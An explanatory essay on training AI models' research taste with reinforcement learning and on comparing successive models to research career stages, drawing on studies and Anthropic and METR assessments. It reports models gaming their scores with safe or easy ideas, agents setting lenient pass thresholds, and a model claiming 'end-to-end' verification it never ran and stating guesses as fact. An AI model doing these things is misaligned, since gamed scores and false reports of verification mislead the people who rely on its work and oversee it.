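To apply reinforcement learning to research choices, a developer could give the model a recent paper, ask for a follow-up experiment and score its choice. For a model with weights θ, training tries to maximise the average score:

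J(θ) = sum over all choices of (probability that the model makes the choice × score of the choice)

Suppose the model must choose between experiment A, which scores 1, and experiment B, which scores 0. If it picks A 40% of the time, its average score, J, is 0.4. Training that raises the 40% to 70% raises J to 0.7. In practice, the model usually gives several answers to the same request, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

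*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses a very simple score. An idea earns 1 if it improves a measured result, 0 if it doesn't or if the code fails, and −1 if the answer is in the wrong format. Because the size of the improvement doesn't affect the score, a model could earn the maximum by proposing only small, safe changes.

Ideally, a model's choice of research direction would be scored by whether the research turned out to be worth doing. That can take years to find out, so developers use substitute measures.

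### Four possible scores

| Score | Delay | Noise | Cost | How a model could score well without judging well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a small experiment | Minutes to hours | Chance variation, faulty code | A few dollars and up | Propose safe changes or easy tests |
| Experts' preferences | Minutes to weeks | Experts disagree | Experts' time | Write persuasive proposals |
| Later citations | Years | Fame and fashion | Almost nothing | Follow popular topics |
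| Another model's review | Seconds to minutes | Biases that models share | Cents to dollars | Write what the reviewing model prefers |

Small experiments are the fastest way to get a score from the real world. In Kanke's study, the median experiment took 12 minutes to run. But the agents set their own thresholds for success. Four sets of proposals included a test of whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors, and reviewers thought all four results supported the claim. Three of the tests passed with a threshold of five percentage points, while the fourth failed with a threshold of eight. A developer who rewarded passing would teach the model to set low thresholds.

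Experts can judge importance as well as results, but they value different things. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers to compare research proposals, and found opposite preferences on the same pairs. One researcher may value a new concept while another values wide application. A model that learns the average of their preferences may learn a taste that none of them has.

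Peer reviews are an existing source of expert opinion. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an idea-generating model trained with scores based on reviews of 4,271 conference papers. Its ideas received an innovativeness rating of 3.9, compared with 3.8 for another idea-generating system and 3.1 for an ordinary language model. However, reviewers see finished papers, so their scores also reflect how well the idea was carried out and written up.

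Citations take longer to accumulate and can be misleading for years. Ma and colleagues found that students of future prizewinners had fewer citations than their peers for about ten years. A model trained on citations from those years would have learned to rank the students' papers too low.

A review by another model is quick, but it may be no better than the judgment the developer is trying to improve. For example, the AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents was too lenient. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) describes a system that uses blinded critiques of competing hypotheses to assign training credit to the steps that produced each hypothesis. This lets a model learn before anyone has run a full study, but the resulting scores are only relative and don't measure the probability that any hypothesis is true.

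### Predicting which of two ideas works

Published experiments can provide scores without anyone having to run new ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. The task was to read descriptions of both methods, without the results, and predict which one did better on most of the benchmarks.

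They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs and their correct answers. This is simpler than reinforcement learning but has much the same aim, because when the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0, J is the probability of the right answer. The system could also search older papers. On 1,585 test pairs, each including at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff, it scored 77%, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without this training. A pair counted as correct only if the model got it right in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

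To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 harder pairs about language processing and recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin, and the system was right on 29 (64.4%), a gap that could still be due to chance. Using only the best researcher on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues identified afterwards from the same answers, would have raised the human total to 27. The system's 77% on the full test is a much firmer result, but no people attempted that test.

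The system was about as accurate when the older method won, which suggests it wasn't simply relying on the fact that new methods usually beat old ones in published papers. It also remained accurate when Wen and colleagues attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. However, it tended to favour complex and specialised ideas.

They also tested the system on unpublished ideas from the study in which researchers spent about 100 hours carrying out each idea. In 21 of 33 cases, it correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

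The training set was small compared with the AI research GPT-4.1 had presumably already read. Wen and colleagues think the training brought out an ability that prompting alone did not. This interpretation fits the incentives explanation for weak judgment better than the inexperience explanation. But the same training raised the accuracy of an older model, GPT-3.5, only from 45% to 54%, so a model's existing knowledge matters too.

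In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a much smaller model scored 77.1% on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language processing, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. The small model's advantage disappeared on recent results from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Another version, trained with reinforcement learning, did better on Wen and colleagues' test, scoring 67.5%.

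That training also showed that a model can predict well without giving useful reasons. Mule and colleagues wanted the model to reason before answering, but one version stopped writing any reasoning and still earned rewards. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. A supervisor would worry about a student who gave such reasons, even if the student's predictions were right.

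Both studies train one part of research judgment, predicting which of two methods will do better on a given measure. The model doesn't choose the goal or the methods, so it could predict every result correctly without being able to tell whether a benchmark is useful.

### Training on ideas that agents have run

Journals and conferences publish few failures, so a developer may prefer to collect training data by testing ideas and keeping every result. In *HARPA*, Vasu, Jansen and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent called CodeScientist attempt each of 1,222 proposals five times. About 29% of the proposals succeeded, 52% failed and the rest had unclear results. After training on these outcomes, a small model correctly predicted which of two proposals would succeed in 81% of 186 pairs it had not seen, up from 52% before training.

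An experiment counted as a success if the agent carried it out faithfully, even if the result contradicted the hypothesis. The trained model agreed with a stronger model 80% of the time about which proposal would run successfully, but only 55% of the time about which was more interesting. So it mostly learned to judge feasibility, one of Uri Alon's two axes, and only for this particular agent. Vasu and colleagues compare this to a professor steering a student towards ideas that suit the student's skills. That is sensible for a first project, but a researcher who always chose projects this way would never learn to do anything harder.

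In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the results of executed ideas to train the model that proposed them. The model suggested changes to a program, another model wrote the code, and the measured result became the reward. On one task, improving a method for teaching a small model mathematics, the average accuracy that its ideas produced rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds, still below the original method's 48%. Ideas whose code failed counted as zero, so the model could raise its average by proposing changes that were easier to program.

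The best idea in each round did not improve. On a second task, which was to train a small language model faster, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were versions of the same two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. The model also wrote less and less reasoning before proposing an idea, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning were more complicated and failed to run more often.

The objective helps to explain this. Suppose a safe idea always gains one point, while a bold idea gains ten points 5% of the time and nothing otherwise. Bold ideas gain only half a point on average, so training favours the safe ones. But the chance that a batch of 128 bold ideas contains at least one ten-point success is

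1 − 0.95¹²⁸ ≈ 0.999

A laboratory that can test all 128 ideas and keep the best should want bold ones. Si and colleagues tried penalising ideas that resembled each other but stopped early after seeing no clear benefit, and they consider the problem unsolved.

The training also took a lot of compute. Each idea in the second task used eight GPUs for up to 25 minutes, so one round needed 1,024 GPUs at once, and 68 rounds would take about 29,000 GPU-hours. These were small experiments, chosen because they can be scored quickly and clearly.

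The same feedback was more useful in the context than as a training signal. Si and colleagues gave stronger models the results of earlier ideas and asked for better ones, without changing any weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% on the mathematics task within ten rounds. The best student in a Stanford graduate course that assigned the same problem reached 68.8%. On the speed task, the best program found this way took 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the original program and 2.1 for the best human entry on a public leaderboard. The two approaches used different models, so this isn't a clean comparison.

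Without further training, a model can also help choose experiments. In Foster, Al Omari and colleagues' *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), a model with fixed weights picks which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. With this help, the agent achieved in about 15 hours what otherwise took it 24.

### Training on citations and journal rankings

Citations might be a way to train a model to judge whether other scientists will care about a piece of research, which benchmark results cannot show. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to pick the more cited paper. The model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and chose one, receiving a reward of 1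 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise.

Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion weights from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% that GPT-5.4 scored without this training. The model improved by a similar amount on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in its training pairs. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, so some of what it learned applies beyond one field.

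However, abstracts usually report findings, so the model was judging research after the outcome was known, whereas researchers have to judge an idea before they test it. The model may also have learned which topics are popular. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss papers whose influence comes late.

They then used a trained judge to score a second model's ideas for follow-up research. The second model wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was its share of wins:

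reward = comparisons won ÷ (number of ideas − 1)

In a vote, three other models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the judge used in training had not itself been trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no preference, about three quarters of the improvement came without any citation data, possibly because the model learned to write ideas that other models like. Nobody carried out these ideas, and in the earlier studies of research ideas, models' proposals lost much of their appeal when people carried them out.

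Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to relying on citations because they take years to accumulate and depend on prestige and personal networks. They instead trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a study, using a short pitch that gave the research question and theory but no methods, results or names. Journals have prestige too, but their editors decide whether to publish a study before its citations accumulate.

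For management research, Gong and colleagues gave the same 120 pitches to people, with each person rating some of them:

| Who judged | Correct tier (guessing = 25%) |
|---|---|
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| 48 editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
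| Best trained model | 59.2% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of junior and senior researchers' judgment, and the difference was small. Neither career stage nor familiarity with the topic predicted accuracy. But editors normally read the methods and results, so the test left out much of the information they rely on.

The general models did badly partly because they were lenient. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier. When asked only which of two pitches was better, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time. Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on this task from 76.0% to 84.3%, a much smaller gain than the four-tier scores would suggest. Training therefore taught the models somewhat more about where journals set their cutoffs than about which idea is better.

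Training the model directly on the right answers also worked better than using reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching them through written reasoning. Direct training reached between 55.0% and 59.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 40.3%. Wen and colleagues likewise found that training on written reasoning didn't help. If judgment is largely tacit, examples may teach it better than explanations do, although a better reinforcement learning set-up might have closed the gap.

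### More outcomes than a career, but fewer corrections

A person working full time at the pace of Wen and colleagues' experts would need about 55 years to go through Tong and colleagues' 720,341 pairs. A researcher who finishes two projects a year sees far fewer outcomes. A model can therefore learn from patterns too faint for any one person to notice.

A model trained on pairs of papers learns less from each example than a student does. It learns only which paper did better, while a student can find out why an experiment failed and ask a postdoc whether the idea is still worth pursuing.

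A lesson trained into a model's weights also reaches every copy of the model. A supervisor has to teach each new intern to check surprising results, while a developer can train this habit into a model once for every agent that runs on it. This is a big advantage over teaching people, and over written notes, which help only the agents that find them.

Copying a model also copies its mistakes. If five people each judge correctly 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If five copies of a model are equally accurate but all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is still right only 60% of the time. Human experts share biases too, but students of different supervisors at least have different ones.

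What a model has learned can also go out of date in every copy at once. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on journal decisions from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7% on the recent management pitches, while the same model trained on newer data scored 58.3%. The model trained on older data rated too many pitches as exceptional, apparently because journals had become more selective. An editor would notice standards rising while doing the job, but a model with fixed weights needs new training or updated instructions.

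A mentor's corrections are missing from most training data because nobody writes them down. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, tried to reconstruct part of the research process behind finished papers from the saved history of changes to their code. Only about 4% of roughly 15,000 conference papers had a usable history. Those histories yielded 13,271 decisions, nearly a quarter of which researchers later replaced or abandoned. A code history can show that a student dropped a method, but it doesn't include any advice from a supervisor that led to the change.

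Fan and colleagues' method imitates a mentor who knows how the research turned out. A "teacher" model sees later reviews and results, works out why a "student" model misjudged a proposal, and rewrites the student's scoring rules. A separate check removes anything the student could not have known in advance. The method leaves the weights fixed, but a developer could also train on such corrections.

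### Whether judgment will follow the scores

Models' judgment will probably improve once developers have suitable scores. A few thousand examples produced large gains in several of these experiments, and agents can now produce new examples cheaply. Kanke's 415 experiments cost roughly $1,600 to propose and run, so 6,000 would cost about $24,000 at the same rate. Developers may not have to wait for every result either. Si and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a model trained on past outcomes could score new ideas immediately.

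The opposing argument is that easily obtained scores measure the wrong things. Small experiments can't show whether an idea will work in a larger model or matter to anyone. A developer who waited five years for citations would now be training on papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A trained judge model can avoid the wait, but a model trained to score well with it will also learn its mistakes. Kahneman and Klein's requirement of quick, clear feedback is hard to meet for models as well as for people.

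Based on the experiments so far, models will probably get much better at predicting what will work, because those predictions can be scored quickly and in large numbers. They will probably improve more slowly at judging what is worth doing, because the best evidence for this so far comes from citations and journal rankings, which measure reputation as well as value.

None of these experiments trained a model to decide how much evidence is enough or when to stop, but those decisions may be easier to score than judgments of importance. A developer could create research problems with known answers, deduct points for each experiment the model runs, and award points for reaching the right conclusion. The developer could then penalize a model the same day for giving up on a good idea after one weak test.

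## Whether successive models follow the stages of a research career

Newer models tend to have better judgment than older ones, and people often compare the improvement to a career in which last year's model was a student, this year's is an intern, and a later one will be a researcher. The comparison implies that models will gain skills in the same order as human researchers.

### Schwartz's ladder

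Schwartz, the physicist who supervised Claude's particle physics paper, gives the most precise timeline. He thinks models reached the level of a first-year graduate student around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for almost any course at Harvard. He thinks Claude Opus 4.5 had reached second-year level, the level of the project it did for him, by December 2025. He predicts by "blunt extrapolation" that models will be at doctoral or postdoctoral level in about March 2027.

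His two dates are four months apart, so models gained a year of graduate school every four months. The 15 months from December 2025 to March 2027 would then add

15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 years

which takes a second-year student almost to the sixth year, about when many American physics students finish. But a straight line fits any two points. The first point also measures passing courses, while the second measures completing a project.

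Schwartz isn't sure how models will progress. Experts might train them, they might train themselves, or both. He finds models "profoundly creative" and thinks they lack only taste, "a sense of which paths might be fruitful before walking them." In his department, students need taste from the third year on, when they choose their own direction and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong. The forecast therefore assumes that models will acquire taste as quickly as they acquired skills that don't require it.

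Schwartz also spoke at a physics conference in March 2026, where he predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, reports that Schwartz measured the models' intellectual growth by their number of weights, which he said was rising about tenfold a year. The next speaker, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, disagreed. Speaking for himself, he argued that asking good questions was still entirely a human job, and that models give the consensus answer to a hard question when the best physicists would give a different one. Both men thought AI might learn to ask good questions in the next decade.

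A decade is much longer than the one year in Schwartz's extrapolation. Unless models learn to ask good questions very early in the decade, they would have to reach postdoctoral level without that skill, which postdocs are normally expected to have.

### A fixed order of skills

Schwartz chose a second-year project because he reasoned that an AI that failed at it would certainly fail at the more creative projects of later years. This reasoning holds only if skills come in a fixed order. Test designers call a set of tests a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman, if anyone who passes a harder test also passes all the easier ones. You can then work out which tests a person passed from how many they passed. Four tests allow 16 combinations of passes and failures, but only five of them fit a perfect Guttman scale.

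Universities partly enforce this order. Students usually have to pass their courses before they write a thesis, and a sensible supervisor gives them an easy problem first. Even so, human skills don't develop very evenly. The doctoral students in biology who improved at analysing data over four years got no better at writing hypotheses.

Models have so far roughly followed the order of a research career, although nobody enforces it. They could do coursework before they could do projects, and they do projects better than they choose research directions. But reinforcement learning would produce the same order even if seniority had nothing to do with it, because a program can mark an exam, while a well-defined project is harder to score and a research direction is harder still. To tell whether seniority or ease of scoring explains the order, we need tasks that come late in a career but are easy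 to score, or early but hard to score.

### Whether a model could do an entry-level job

During 2026, Anthropic asked its staff whether its models could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer (L4 in its grading system). It asked because it considers AI that automates research a possible threat to international security.

In February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The most sceptical answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so a respondent who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was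 zero.

Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the other 11, to clarify what they meant. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but thought people might feel pushed towards reassuring answers in a conversation. It also objected to a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but mainly because of its own tests and the model's record in public use. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

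Sixteen people is also a very small sample. Suppose 17% of Anthropic's researchers thought the model was good enough. The chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is

(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

so even a unanimous "no" would be compatible with about one colleague in six saying "yes".

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, because the previous model's numbers had fallen after such discussions, but it didn't hold them this time.

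Before any follow-up, about 31% of staff in the first survey (5 of 16) and 28% in the second (5 of 18) gave one of the more favourable answers. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a striking leap over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, yet the share of staff who saw it as a plausible junior colleague didn't rise. The model may still have been better at research, since the answer options seem to have differed and the surveys were too small to detect anything but a huge change. A larger survey would have reduced the effect of chance variation but would still have measured opinions, and METR doubts, based on its randomised trials with software developers, that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

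The weaknesses staff reported are more useful than the vote. Compared with an L4, Mythos Preview had worse taste and was worse at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its work, following instructions and telling knowledge from guesswork. Taste is a late skill on Schwartz's ladder, but employers expect interns to follow instructions in their first week. Outside testers found a similar mixture. According to the summary page *METR*, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, test and implement those insights. But the model was poor at judging the quality of ideas and drew overconfident conclusions.

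### The later models

In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and judged, mainly from daily use, that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. For the system card, Anthropic had Claude search 886 everyday uses for problems, including mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 of them (4.6%), the model stated a guess as fact without checking. In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. When one user asked it to rebuild a revenue report, it checked the code without running it and reported verifying the result "end-to-end", but the report failed as soon as the user ran it.

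While another user was in a video meeting, the model built its own screenshot tool, which risked taking over the browser. The user's preferred method was already in the model's notes, and it worked on the first run. These mistakes differ from those of a junior researcher who needs a few more years to develop taste.

METR (2026) gave the same model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model METR had tested could do. But on a more open-ended research task, it focused on the wrong measures of success and the wrong information.

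Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5, and again on Mythos 5.1 in September. It described Mythos 5.1's weaknesses as "more modest" than those of some earlier models, although the model still exaggerated how complete its work was and sometimes kept repeating actions that weren't working. Anthropic also uses a test called CoBench, in which a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a real problem that the company's engineers solved. Anthropic expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that threshold and slightly below Opus 5, even though staff found it somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work.

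METR's comments in the same card are the clearest on judgment. Mythos 5.1 was especially strong in a competition to train a small language model efficiently, where it got plenty of objective feedback, but it fell short of experts at writing an open-ended research report and rating conceptual arguments. METR expects real AI research to depend more on foresight and creating one's own feedback than these tests usually do.

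In November, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 also did not cross the company's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card on a biology exercise in which the model saved experts a lot of time but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, it overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

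Anthropic changed which researchers it compared its models with. Its early surveys asked about an entry-level (L4) job. The later verdicts concern Anthropic's researchers in general, "especially relatively senior ones", and the section on automated research for Mythos 5.1 has no entry-level survey. A model could fall far short of a senior researcher and still be able to do an L4's job, so these verdicts don't show whether any model can do the entry-level job. They also depend heavily on impressions. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the check "mostly a vibe check".

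### Faster research without a promotion

A laboratory's research may speed up before its models reach the next career stage. On November 5, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate as about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. He thinks Anthropic should therefore have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the company's threshold, which a model can meet either by replacing the research staff or by dramatically accelerating progress.

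Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

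If the estimate is about right, progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in speed while the company believed its models were not close to replacing its researchers. METR had pointed out in the spring that AI could massively speed up research by doing all the experiments and engineering while people still chose the direction. Hiring more juniors wouldn't normally have this effect, because somebody has to train and supervise them, and a junior can't work on hundreds of tasks at once.

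### Mathematics

Proving a famous conjecture is one of the hardest things a mathematician can do, but it is unusually easy to score because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable form. In 2026, AI proved results that senior mathematicians had long sought. If models acquired skills in the same order as human researchers, a system that could do this would already have learned to tell a user honestly whether it had run a test.

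The mathematicians had posed these problems. A famous open problem has already passed the kind of selection that Richard Hamming and Uri Alon describe. Generations of experts have agreed that the answer matters, stated exactly what would count as an answer, and often worked out what would follow from it. A model that solves such a problem doesn't need to make any of those judgments. The two black hole problems that Claude solved before the release of Fable 5.2 were also open problems, so physicists had at least identified them.

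It is harder to say who chose the approach. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people chose both the problem and the approach. Pierre de Fermat stated the theorem in the 17th century, Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, and Anthropic's model translated a proof into a form a computer could check. Schwartz chose the problem for his project and told Claude which part of the central formula to rederive. He also mentions a paper by his Harvard colleague Andrew Strominger and others, for which an unreleased OpenAI model did one difficult calculation with little help. Schwartz wrote in early 2026 that people still had to point the models in the right direction in all these physics projects.

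A long-open conjecture is different because at least one essential idea had to be new. If anyone had known an approach that worked, the conjecture would no longer have been open. If the model supplied that idea, it did something that sounds very much like seeing which path might be fruitful, which Schwartz says models can't do.

But a system that can try enough paths doesn't need to see very far ahead. Suppose each line of attack on a problem has a one in a thousand chance of working. The chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts succeeds is

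1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A person who tried a new line of attack every month would need 250 years to make 3,000 attempts, while a company can run them in parallel and have a computer reject the failures. A long proof involves far too many possible steps to find by trying them at random, so the system must have some sense of which ones are promising. This form of judgment may be the easiest to train, because checking the proof shows immediately whether the model's choices were right.

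"Choice of direction" covers at least two abilities that usually go together in people, choosing a goal and choosing a path to a fixed goal. The mathematical results suggest that AI can be extraordinarily good at choosing a path when a computer can check every step, but they provide hardly any evidence about how well it chooses goals.

In mathematics, AI systems have progressed in roughly the order a talented mathematician might, only much faster. A Google DeepMind system earned a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a version of Gemini reached gold standard the next year. In 2026, AI systems proved long-sought results. The order no longer holds when we include the other things a mathematician learns along the way.

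Niels Henrik Abel was in his early twenties when he proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, so a famous proof isn't strictly a sign of seniority. But a university that hired a young Abel could reasonably expect him to suggest good problems, notice when a student's argument was wrong and admit when he hadn't checked something, because in people these abilities tend to come with the talent and training that such a proof requires. A model that can produce such a proof may not have them, so someone has to test it for each one separately.

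### An uneven profile

The rival description is that AI is "jagged", far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others that look similar. In November 2026, Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and he thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies.

In one test, Mollick asked the model to turn a notoriously hard literature course, which W. H. Auden taught in 1941 with 6,000 pages of reading, into something people would enjoy. The model built a website with a piece on each of 35 major works and annotated the poems with Auden's published comments. He thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a children's game in which the user had to ring bells. The model also wrote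 confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

Mollick isn't always sure whether such failures come from the AI's lack of taste, a difference between its taste and his, or his own vague instructions. This uncertainty makes the gaps hard to measure. He also uses the career comparison, saying he would have been impressed if a team of his business students had produced the plan that Fable wrote for a new company.

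"Jagged" is an easy description to defend, because almost any mixture of successes and failures fits it. It becomes testable once somebody says where the gaps should be. The usual answer is that models are strong where a program can score the work and weak where it can't. The two descriptions then make different predictions about four kinds of task:

| | Easy to score automatically | Hard to score automatically |
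|---|---|---|
| Usual early in a career | Coursework: strong | Understanding the organisation's priorities: weak |
| Usual late in a career | Proving a long-open conjecture: strong | Designing tests that other researchers want to use: weak |

In the table, models' strength differs between the columns. If successive models followed the stages of a research career, they should instead be strong across the top row before they are strong anywhere in the bottom one. The four examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate the contrast but don't prove it.

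The entry on designing tests comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR rates models by how long a person would need to do the tasks the models can complete. METR originally found that this length doubled about every seven months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress continued on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

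Some failures don't fit the columns. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes misreported whether it had run a test, which a program can easily check. The scoring explanation can still hold if training rewarded the finished work and seldom compared it with the model's report. But "easy to score" would then have to mean "actually scored by developers", which is harder for outsiders to check and makes the prediction weaker.

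Human researchers also have uneven skills. Some physicists, for example, are brilliant at calculation but choose dull problems. Models differ from people in the degree of unevenness, and that difference may be shrinking, since Anthropic found Mythos 5.1's weaknesses more modest than those of some earlier models. If every weakness eventually disappears, it will matter little whether career stages or uneven skills better described the models' development.

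If successive models follow the stages of a research career, a model that does postdoctoral work should need about as much checking as a postdoc. If their skills improve unevenly instead, success on a hard task is weak evidence about an easier task of another kind, so a supervisor can never relax checks on all of a model's work at once. A skill might also jump from poor to expert, without an intermediate student stage, as soon as developers find a good way to score it.

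March 2027, the date Schwartz gives, will be a fair time to compare models with human researchers. By then, a model might well complete a calculation that would earn a physicist a postdoctoral job. If models follow the career stages Schwartz describes, the same model should also be able to choose which calculation to do next, and it shouldn't fabricate plots.
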